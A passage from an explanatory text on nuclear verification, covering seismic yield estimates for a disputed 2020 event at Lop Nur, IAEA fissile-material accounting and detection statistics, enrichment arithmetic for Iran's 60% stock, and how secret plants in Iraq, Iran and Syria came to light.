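which is 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons. With a slope of 1, which the council prefers for magnitudes below 4, log Y is −1.70 and the yield is 20 tons. Osugi reports that NORSAR's estimate is 3 to 15 tons. SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department.

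All these figures are for an explosion in contact with the rock. Multiplying them by the decoupling factors gives the yield of a muffled explosion with the same signal.

| Basis | In contact with rock (tons) | Factor 20 (tons) | Factor 40 (tons) | Factor 70, as in salt (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 0.75 | 5.4 | 110 | 220 | 380 |
| Slope of 1 | 20 | 400 | 800 | 1,400 |
| NORSAR | 3–15 | 60–300 | 120–600 | 210–1,050 |
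| State Department, according to SWP | 10 | 200 | 400 | 700 |

The last column is probably too high for Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the site is built into a salt lake and so suits decoupling, but Liang points out that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock. A well-muffled explosion would therefore probably have been about 60 to 800 tons. If the cavity muffled it poorly, the yield would have been lower.

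The magnitude is also uncertain. A reading from one station can easily be wrong by 0.3 units, which alone would halve or double the 20-ton figure. The formula also comes from much larger explosions, and nobody knows how well it holds for ones this small.

SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the signal indicates such a yield only if the explosion was decoupled, and the reason to believe it was decoupled is the claim that China was hiding a nuclear test. Christopher Wright, who also studied the 1979 flash and the alleged North Korean test, told Science (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026) that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the same shaking. He saw nothing in the published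 data that was unique to an explosion, a nuclear device or the test site.

### What such small tests could be worth

China has a stronger reason to test than the United States. Computer simulations can check new warhead designs, but they need data from real explosions, and China has comparatively little. It carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, and according to SWP its instruments were cruder. China now has about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

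The military value of a test depends on its yield. In Liang's summary of the National Research Council's findings, an explosion barely above the point where a chain reaction sustains itself is useful mainly for checking safety and parts of the computer models. Yields up to 100 tons can also help a state develop simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state can improve implosion designs and test compact weapons. The decoupling factor therefore also affects how useful the 2020 event could have been. At 5 to 20 tons, it would have been of limited use to an established nuclear power, but at several hundred tons it could have helped China develop new warheads.

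Small tests are often used to check that a warhead won't produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash or a fire. SWP thinks that 200 to 400 tons would be too much for such a test, and considers work on new warheads more plausible. But Rodgers and Bermudez note that an American safety test in 1957, Coulomb-C, unexpectedly produced 500 tons. They suggest that China may have had a similar accident, or may have wanted to learn how a decoupled explosion registers on monitoring equipment in order to detect other countries' tests.

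Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Brumfiel that China might want low-yield weapons for a limited war or new designs for hypersonic weapons. He takes the American claim seriously, partly because the site has been so active. Other analysts have found new tunnels and large drilling rigs there in satellite images. This activity shows that China is maintaining or expanding its ability to test, but the United States and Russia have built similar facilities at their own sites. A motive and an active test site make a secret test more plausible, but they don't establish what caused the signal of 22 June.

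### What could settle the case

The most useful records are probably in China. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University who worked on the Kara Sea and North Korean cases, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have data from stations closer to the event. Records from several nearby stations could establish its location and depth. A depth of 10 km or more would all but rule out a nuclear test. A shallow source in one of the tunnel areas would greatly strengthen the American claim, but would not show whether the explosion was nuclear.

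The United States may also have better evidence. Intercepted conversations, pictures of equipment being moved into a tunnel, or radioactive material collected by an American aircraft could each provide information that the seismic record cannot. Yeaw said in February that he believed "more will be coming". Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive material from the event.

The xenon and argon-37 that inspectors would look for at the site decayed years ago, but a cavity could still be there. Inspectors could search for one by measuring small changes in gravity and in the ground's electrical resistance, or by sending artificial seismic waves through the rock. If they found a suspicious cavity, they could drill for solid debris. Ruthenium-106, a fission product, has a half-life of about a year, so about 1% of what an explosion in June 2020 produced would remain in December 2026.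 Practically none would be left from China's last declared test in 1996, so inspectors could tell the two apart.

The treaty's inspection procedure would suit this case poorly even if it were in force. A circular inspection area of 1,000 square km is about 36 km across, so it could not contain both of the CTBTO's positions, let alone the known test areas. The United States would have to choose one place and persuade 30 members of the Executive Council that the choice was sound. Consultations might produce an answer sooner. Osugi also suggests that China could announce large chemical explosions in advance, but the treaty's notification threshold is 300 tons, and a chemical blast of 5 to 20 tons would not have reached it.

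More seismometers near the test sites would be the simplest improvement for future cases. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits around its site in Nevada. Arrays in the region around Novaya Zemlya lower the detection threshold there to magnitude 2.0 to 2.5. With similar coverage around Lop Nur, several stations might have recorded the event of 22 June 2020.

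## Accounting for enriched uranium and plutonium

Even a state that never tests a bomb needs fissile material to build one, and the IAEA checks that nobody takes any from civilian plants. Each plant's operator keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, the state sends the figures to the IAEA in Vienna, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and measuring the material.

A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it doesn't cover mines. The IAEA also has to allow a large exception for submarine fuel, which a state may take out of safeguards if it first makes an arrangement with the agency and undertakes not to use the material in a weapon. In states with voluntary agreements, which include the five recognised nuclear powers, inspectors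 visit only plants they select from a list the government offers.

Inspectors start by comparing the plant with the design drawings the state has submitted, working out where material enters, leaves and collects, and choosing where to measure it. An unexpected pipe or door matters because it could be used to remove material.

### How much material, and how quickly

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, rather than trying to trace every gram. This quantity includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Its goals for how quickly to detect a diversion (the removal of material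 for weapons or for an unknown purpose) roughly match those times.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
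| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes. To get 75 kg of uranium-235 from reactor fuel enriched to 4%, a state would have to divert nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium and then enrich it further.

The 8 kg figure for plutonium can be criticized as too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, so 8 kg is reasonable for a first bomb once losses are included, but a skilled designer could use less. The one-month goal is also long compared with the times in the table. A fully prepared state could turn stolen plutonium into bomb parts before the next monthly check. The IAEA's times are for a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly.

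These goals come from criteria the agency wrote between 1988 and 1995 for each type of plant. The agency now adapts its inspections to each state, and it can inspect some plants less often in states where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can reach that conclusion only if the state has also accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that helps inspectors look for secret plants.

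### Material unaccounted for

At a reactor, inspectors can count fuel assemblies and read their serial numbers. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas are harder to check because material sticks to pipes, goes out with the waste and changes form. At least once a year, the operator usually stops such a plant, cleans out the equipment and measures what is there. The accounts then give the material unaccounted for (MUF):

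MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 1,270 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg, nearly four significant quantities. That may mean theft, but every figure contains a measurement error, so MUF is almost never exactly zero even when nobody has taken anything. MUF can also be negative, when the plant measures more plutonium at the end of the year than the other figures predict.

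The problem is worst at large reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel in acid and separate the plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process about 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. For plants of this type, the IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% of the plutonium handled. At Rokkasho, that would be about 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

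If this 1% is the standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest plant's MUF will be within 80 kg of zero about two years in three. Inspectors who want a false alarm no more than once in 20 years must set the threshold at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. The chance of raising an alarm then depends on how much plutonium someone has taken:

| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
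|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

An annual balance would therefore barely distinguish the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium from no theft. The IAEA calls hiding a theft within measurement error "diversion into MUF". Measuring twice as accurately would halve the amounts in the last three rows, but a loss would still have to exceed 130 kg to have a 95% chance of being detected.

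Real plants have had gaps of this size. In 2003 Japan announced that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at its Tokai plant after 25 years of operation. It later recalculated how much had gone into waste or decayed, and reduced the figure to 59 kg, still about seven significant quantities. At the British plant THORP, a broken pipe leaked acid containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed cell for months before staff discovered the leak in 2005. There was no evidence of theft in either case.

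### More frequent balances

Calculating the material balance every month reduces the plutonium in each balance to about 667 kg, and a 1% error to 6.7 kg. Operators can do this without emptying the plant by estimating how much material is in the tanks and pipes, a method called near-real-time accountancy.

Monthly balances help much more when a thief takes a large amount at once. If inspectors still want only a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, they have to set a stricter threshold for each of the 12 balances, about 2.6 times the monthly error. The chance of catching a sudden theft of 24 kg then rises from 9% with an annual balance to about 83% with monthly ones. For a theft of 8 kg, it rises only from 6% to 8%.

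Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who takes two-thirds of a kilogram a month also has 8 kg after a year, but each loss is a tenth of the monthly error. Inspectors can add up the monthly results, which helps if the errors are independent, because twelve independent errors of 6.7 kg combine to about 23 kg. If the errors all come from one badly calibrated tank, they add up to 80 kg again, just as a wrong geological constant shifted every estimate of Soviet test yields in the same direction.

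These calculations leave out the error in estimating how much material is inside the plant. That error does not shrink as balances become more frequent, so weekly or daily balances help less than calculated, though they still reveal a large loss sooner.

### Seals, cameras and monitors

Measurements alone are not enough, so the IAEA also checks whether material has been moved. After measuring a container, inspectors can seal it. A traditional metal seal joins the ends of a wire inside a small cap. Inspectors record the random scratches inside the cap before using the seal and compare them when they remove it, so they would notice a replacement. Electronic seals pass light through a fibre-optic loop and record the time whenever someone opens the loop.

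Cameras cover places where seals would get in the way, such as the pool where a reactor's spent fuel cools. They take pictures at set intervals or when something moves, and digitally sign the files so that inspectors can tell if anyone has altered them. Some send data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

Other instruments take measurements while a plant is running. In an enrichment plant, a detector on a pipe counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits, while pressure and temperature sensors show how much uranium gas the pipe holds. Together, the readings give the enrichment level, so the IAEA can learn that a plant licensed for 5% is making 20% without waiting for a laboratory result. In a reprocessing plant, sensors track the level and density of liquid in the tanks. If the level drops when no transfer is due, this can reveal a loss too small to stand out in the annual accounts.

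These tools give the agency what it calls continuity of knowledge. If inspectors have measured a cylinder and its seal is intact, they don't have to measure it again at every visit. A camera cannot weigh plutonium, however, and a power cut can leave a gap in the record. Someone may also interfere with the equipment. The IAEA plans for several ways of hiding a diversion, most of which call for a different check:

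| Method of hiding a diversion | How inspectors can expose it |
|---|---|
| Tampering with seals or cameras | Signs of opening, gaps in the data |
| Overstating the amount lost as waste | Independent samples of the waste |
| Borrowing material from another plant during an inspection | Visits to both plants at the same time, or at short notice |
| Replacing fuel with dummies | Radiation measurements |
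| Keeping inspectors out | No technical remedy |

### Random checks

A large store may hold thousands of items, and measuring all of them would take too long. Inspectors choose some at random. If a share f of the items is false, and a check always exposes a false item, the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the items are false, each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a genuine item, and the chance that all n checks do so is (1 − f)^n. With 1% of the items false, 300 checks therefore have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false item. The chance is about the same whether the store holds 10,000 items or a million, as long as the sample is only a small part of it. In a smaller store the chance is higher, because inspectors do not check the same item twice. With ten false items among 1,000, 300 checks would find at least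 one about 97% of the time.

Theft is harder to detect when a thief needs to replace only a few items with dummies. If each can in a store of 1,000 holds 100 grams of plutonium, a thief needs 80 cans for a significant quantity, and about 37 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If each item is a spent fuel assembly with 4 kg of plutonium, two assemblies are enough, and inspectors would have to check about 776 of the 1,000 for the same chance. Seals and cameras are especially valuable in such cases.

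A thief could also take a little from every item. A quick check may miss such a small difference, so inspectors combine many rough measurements with a few precise ones. If each check detects a false item only half the time, the 300 checks in the first example have a 78% chance of detecting one, instead of 95%.

The IAEA sometimes aims for less than a 95% chance of detection. In one of its examples, an inspection of fresh fuel has a 50% chance of detecting missing or dummy items, which takes only 69 checks if 1% of the items are false. A 50% chance may be enough for deterrence, but finding no problems would be poor evidence that nothing was missing.

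### Why 60% is close to weapons grade

Iran is the hardest current case because it had made highly enriched uranium under inspection before inspectors lost access to it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60%. Reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% or so required for weapons, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when a plant has to remove about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235 it keeps.

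Engineers calculate the effort as separative work. They give each kilogram of uranium, with a share x of uranium-235, the value

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

The work is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the value of the uranium fed in. Making 1 kg at 90% from natural uranium takes 218 kg of feed and 193 units of work, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Starting from 60%, it takes 1.5 kg of feed. The work is then

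1 × 1.76 + 0.5 × 5.77 − 1.5 × 0.08 ≈ 4.5 units

which is about 2% of the total.

| Starting enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | 218 kg | 0% |
| 5% | 19 | 19 kg | 71% |
| 20% | 4 | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 1.5 kg | 98% |

If 170 linked centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the two kinds of uranium, each did 5 units of separation work a year, they would need more than six years to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium. Starting from 60% enriched uranium, they would need less than eight weeks, or about half that if the operator left 20% uranium-235 in the waste. A state would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a working bomb.

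### What the IAEA knew in June 2025

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Of this, 9,040.5 kg was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. The figures in the last two columns below assume that each batch is at its maximum enrichment, so they are upper limits.

| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
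|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The uranium enriched to 60% made up less than 5% of the mass but was by far the most dangerous part. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

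The figure of 440.9 kg is unusually firm because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. That 8 kg held about a fifth of a significant quantity of uranium-235. The agency knew much less about other parts of the programme. It had had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so it did not know how many centrifuges Iran had.

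### What the strikes broke

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The IAEA (2025) announced in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

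The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped a second time. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. They can learn almost nothing about the uranium enriched to 60% from regular access to Bushehr.

That uranium probably survived the strikes of June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The images cannot show whether the vehicles were there to repair the site, guard it or move cylinders. The whole stock at 60% is about 650 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which would fill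 less than 0.15 cubic metres as a solid. Safe storage needs more room, because the cylinders have to stay apart to prevent a chain reaction, but a few trucks could carry them.

The IAEA therefore still cites 440.9 kg, but only as the amount on the day the bombing began. It has told member states that it cannot give any information on the stock's current size, composition or location. By early December 2026, inspectors had gone almost 18 months without making a check they normally make every month.

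There is a similar gap at a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex. If so, the uranium could be next to a place to enrich it further, although nobody outside Iran knows whether the plant has any working centrifuges.

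### The position at the end of 2026

Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss the return of inspectors while the United States was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. In a statement to member states, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran argued that there was no guarantee that inspectors' findings "would not be used for further attacks". The United States sits on the IAEA's board and would see those findings.

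This is a real weakness of accounting, because a useful inspection report records where the material is and how much there is, which would also help someone planning to bomb it. But keeping that information secret would also hide a diversion, and the agency holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The dispute also began before the bombing. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, the board found Iran in breach over its failure to cooperate on undeclared material and activities.

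The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November 2026 and pointed out that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out. The IAEA suggested "technical and gradual measures" as a way to start again. Nothing had come of this by early December, when Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said no IAEA inspectors were in the country and Iran's leader had not authorised talks (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)). He expected Iranian experts to rebuild the damaged plants.

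If inspectors return, they will have to find the cylinders, weigh them and measure their enrichment again, because the old seals and camera records will not be enough. Finding all 440.9 kg at 60% would be strong evidence that Iran had not diverted the stock. A shortfall would be much harder to interpret. The missing uranium might be under rubble, have leaked from a broken cylinder or have been taken away, and inspectors would have no continuous record from which to tell. Even a shortfall of about 42 kg, less than a tenth of the stock, would matter, because that much uranium at 60% contains one significant quantity.

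## Finding undeclared nuclear plants

Accounting covers only the material inspectors know about. A state could pass every check at its declared plants while enriching uranium in a building it had never mentioned. Inspectors therefore check both that a state's declaration is correct, meaning the listed material is where the state says it is and in the stated amounts, and that it is complete, meaning the state has left nothing out.

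The standard safeguards agreement covers both reported and unreported material, and the governments that negotiated it rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what the state had reported. But on routine inspections, inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared plants. The agreement also allows special inspections elsewhere, but before 1991 the IAEA had not used them to look for secret sites. For 20 years the agency assessed each plant separately and checked mainly that the declared material was still there.

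### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors came twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no firm information.

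After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect it. Iraq replied on 18 April 1991 that it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it listed roughly what the inspectors already knew about. The first team arrived in May and found most of the safeguarded material, including reactor fuel that the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. At another site, Tarmiya, the team noticed an enormous electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said the plant made transformers, but that did not explain the electricity supply or the cabinets.

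Tarmiya was an enrichment plant. It used calutrons, machines in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. Uranium-235 atoms are about 1% lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so they follow a slightly tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them for a cheaper method. Experts from that wartime programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were calutron magnets, near Tuwaitha just after the first team had left.

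The second team went to an army camp where the equipment had been taken, but guards turned the inspectors away. When they got in three days later, the equipment was gone. On 28 June they arrived without warning at another camp. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly 100 vehicles loaded with calutron parts. Iraq declared a large enrichment programme on 7 July, and the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 18 July, according to the agency's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

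Dillon and Baute, who both led the agency's Iraq team, write in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that the programme had cost more than $3 billion. They calculate that Tarmiya and a second calutron plant, both unfinished, would together have made about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. Iraq also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported, and it had made a few grams of plutonium by irradiating undeclared fuel in a reactor that inspectors visited.

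Some of the programme stayed hidden until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the minister in charge, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had started a crash programme to turn its safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb. It had planned to enrich the fuel further with 50 centrifuges. The one good machine it had built did about 2 units of separative work a year, so 50 would have done about 100, enough to make only half a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium. But the reactor fuel was already highly enriched, so most of the separative work had been done. With two inspections a year, months might have passed before anyone noticed the fuel was missing.

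Dillon and Baute accept that safeguards failed in Iraq, but blame the system rather than the IAEA's staff. This is only partly convincing, because the agreement already gave the agency the right to look further. The inspectors' bigger problem was that they did not know where to look. Dillon and Baute add that press reports from the late 1980s should have aroused suspicion, and that intelligence agencies presumably knew more but did not share it.

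### The Additional Protocol

In February 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could check whether states' declarations were complete. Inspectors still needed better tools, and in May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can voluntarily add to their safeguards agreements.

| | Standard agreement | Added by the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, manufacture and export of certain equipment |
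| Access | Agreed points in declared plants, and special inspections elsewhere | Other buildings on declared sites, sometimes at two hours' notice, and other places at 24 hours' notice |
| Environmental samples | Where inspectors already have access | Any location the IAEA names |

The wider declarations let analysts check one part of a state's account against another. For example, if a state makes centrifuge parts but has declared no enrichment plant, the IAEA can ask what the parts are for. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the notice periods. They are short because a state can move equipment quickly, as Iraq did. To protect commercial secrets, the state can still restrict what inspectors see. If it cannot let them into an undeclared place, it must try to satisfy them another way, such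 as by allowing samples from neighbouring land.

At the end of 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. By June 2026, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia had joined them, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not. Argentina and Brazil have enrichment plants. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

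Even when a state applies the protocol, the IAEA can take years to conclude that the state has no undeclared material. In June 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, said the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

### From a cotton cloth to a single particle

Every nuclear process releases a little material, however well sealed the equipment is, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Inspectors began using this fact in Iraq, where they wiped wreckage with cotton towels. Swipe sampling now works like this:

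1. An inspector in clean gloves wipes a 10 cm square of cotton over a surface where dust collects, then seals it in two bags. The inspector also takes a swipe before starting, to check that the kit is clean.
2. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, screens the swipe for radioactivity and gives it a code, so that outside analysts do not know which country it came from. It then sends swipes to some of its 24 partner laboratories.
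3. A partner laboratory moves particles from the cloth onto a small disc and fires a beam of ions at them. The beam knocks atoms loose and gives some of them an electric charge. A magnet then separates these by mass, as in a calutron, and a detector counts them.
4. Another laboratory may dissolve a whole swipe and measure the average composition of its uranium and plutonium.

The measurements can detect less than a trillionth of a gram. A grain of uranium oxide one micrometre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram and contains roughly 12 billion uranium atoms. Grains are best measured separately because an average can hide the evidence. If a swipe holds 999 grains of natural uranium and one equally large grain enriched to 60%, the average enrichment is less than 0.8%, which might pass for natural uranium with a small measurement error, whereas separate measurements would clearly show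 the enriched grain.

Analysts learn different things from different isotopes:

| Measurement | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 relative to uranium-238 | How far someone enriched the uranium |
| Uranium-236 | Whether the uranium was ever in a reactor, since nature contains almost none |
| Plutonium-240 relative to plutonium-239 | How long the fuel stayed in the reactor |
| Americium-241 relative to plutonium-241 | When someone separated the plutonium, because plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years |

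The americium measurement exposed a false declaration in 1992. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but samples indicated that it had done so several times over about three years.

### Highly enriched particles in Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a nuclear plant at Natanz. Iran told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges itself and had never tested them with uranium. In 2003 inspectors took swipe samples at Natanz before any declared uranium had gone into the centrifuges, and laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in the samples.

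Iran then changed its account, saying that it had bought centrifuge parts through foreign middlemen and that the particles had come with them. Inspectors also wanted samples from Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had developed centrifuges. Iran refused until August 2003 and renovated the building before allowing the sampling, but the swipes still picked up enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium.

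If Iran's contamination story was true, the imported parts should have carried highly enriched dust that matched dust on the supplier's equipment. The parts had come from a Pakistani-run smuggling network, and in 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge components for comparison. The agency reported that September that the results, on balance, supported Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles, but it could not account for all the low-enriched ones.

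The particles showed that Iran had lied about its imports and its tests, but not that it had made highly enriched uranium. Inspectors needed two more years and another country's help to distinguish the two. Particles also provide little information about quantity. In January 2023, inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant, which was declared to enrich to 60%. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the particles alone could not show how much uranium had reached that level.

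### Pictures, publications and tips

Swipes are useful only once inspectors know where to take them. Satellite images can show new buildings, fences and tunnel entrances, as well as the heat and often steam that a running reactor gives off. The IAEA uses such images to monitor North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon without access to the country. Grossi judged in June 2025 that the reactor was probably still operating, according to UN News (2025).

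Centrifuge plants are much harder to spot. Making one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium a year from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of separative work. At 5 units per machine, that takes around 1,070 centrifuges, which would fit in an ordinary industrial hall and give off little heat. Analysts therefore also search scientific papers, company records and news reports for signs of a hidden programme, and rely heavily on tips from governments.

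Tips can be wrong, and the governments that supply them may have their own reasons for making an accusation. In early 2003 the United States and Britain said Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The IAEA found no sign of this and showed that documents describing Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forged. American searchers also found no revived programme after the invasion.

Most of the best-known secret plants nevertheless came to light because of information from outside the IAEA:

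| Plant | When it came to light | How |
|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | 1991 | Post-war inspections and reconnaissance photographs |
| Natanz, Iran | 2002 | Iranian opposition group |
| Reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Syria | 2007 | Israeli intelligence and an air strike |
| Fordow, Iran | 2009 | American, British and French intelligence |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

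### An early discovery and a late one

Fordow is the best example of early discovery. Western intelligence agencies had watched Iran build it inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders made it public. Inspectors arrived in October, before Iran had installed any centrifuges.

Iran's Fordow plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran's centrifuges at the time typically did about one unit of enrichment work a year each, so the full plant would have done about 3,000 units a year. A large power reactor needs over 100,000 units a year, so Fordow would have been of little use for power. But it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for about two bombs a year if Iran had fed it uranium already enriched to 5%.

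Iran argued that it had to declare a plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA replied that Iran had agreed in 2003 to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and could not withdraw from that commitment on its own.

Syria's reactor took much longer to confirm. After Israel bombed it in September 2007, Syria cleared the rubble, put up a new building and said the site had nothing to do with nuclear work. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli bombs, which the IAEA considered unlikely. In 2011 the agency judged that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, but Syria did not let inspectors back to confirm it.

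Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in August 2026 the new authorities led inspectors to the site and to a hidden store. The inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). That is about seven significant quantities. The IAEA also established that Syria had run an undeclared plant to make the fuel. Grossi said the reactor was almost complete and of a type that produces material for weapons very efficiently (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). The board closed the case on 9 September, almost two decades after it began (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*, 2026).

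By 2011 the IAEA had reached the right conclusion about the building from images and a few particles, but it could not account for the fuel until after a change of government.

### When a state refuses access

Critics of safeguards argue that inspectors can go only where a government lets them. In February 1993, after the plutonium samples had contradicted North Korea's declaration, the IAEA asked the country for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT. After Iraq's military defeat, inspectors there had Security Council backing and rights that Dillon and Baute call "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede", but Iraq still hid the location of its main centrifuge centre from them until 1995.

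The IAEA holds that a state consents to inspections when it accepts a safeguards agreement and cannot withdraw that consent whenever an inspection is inconvenient. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

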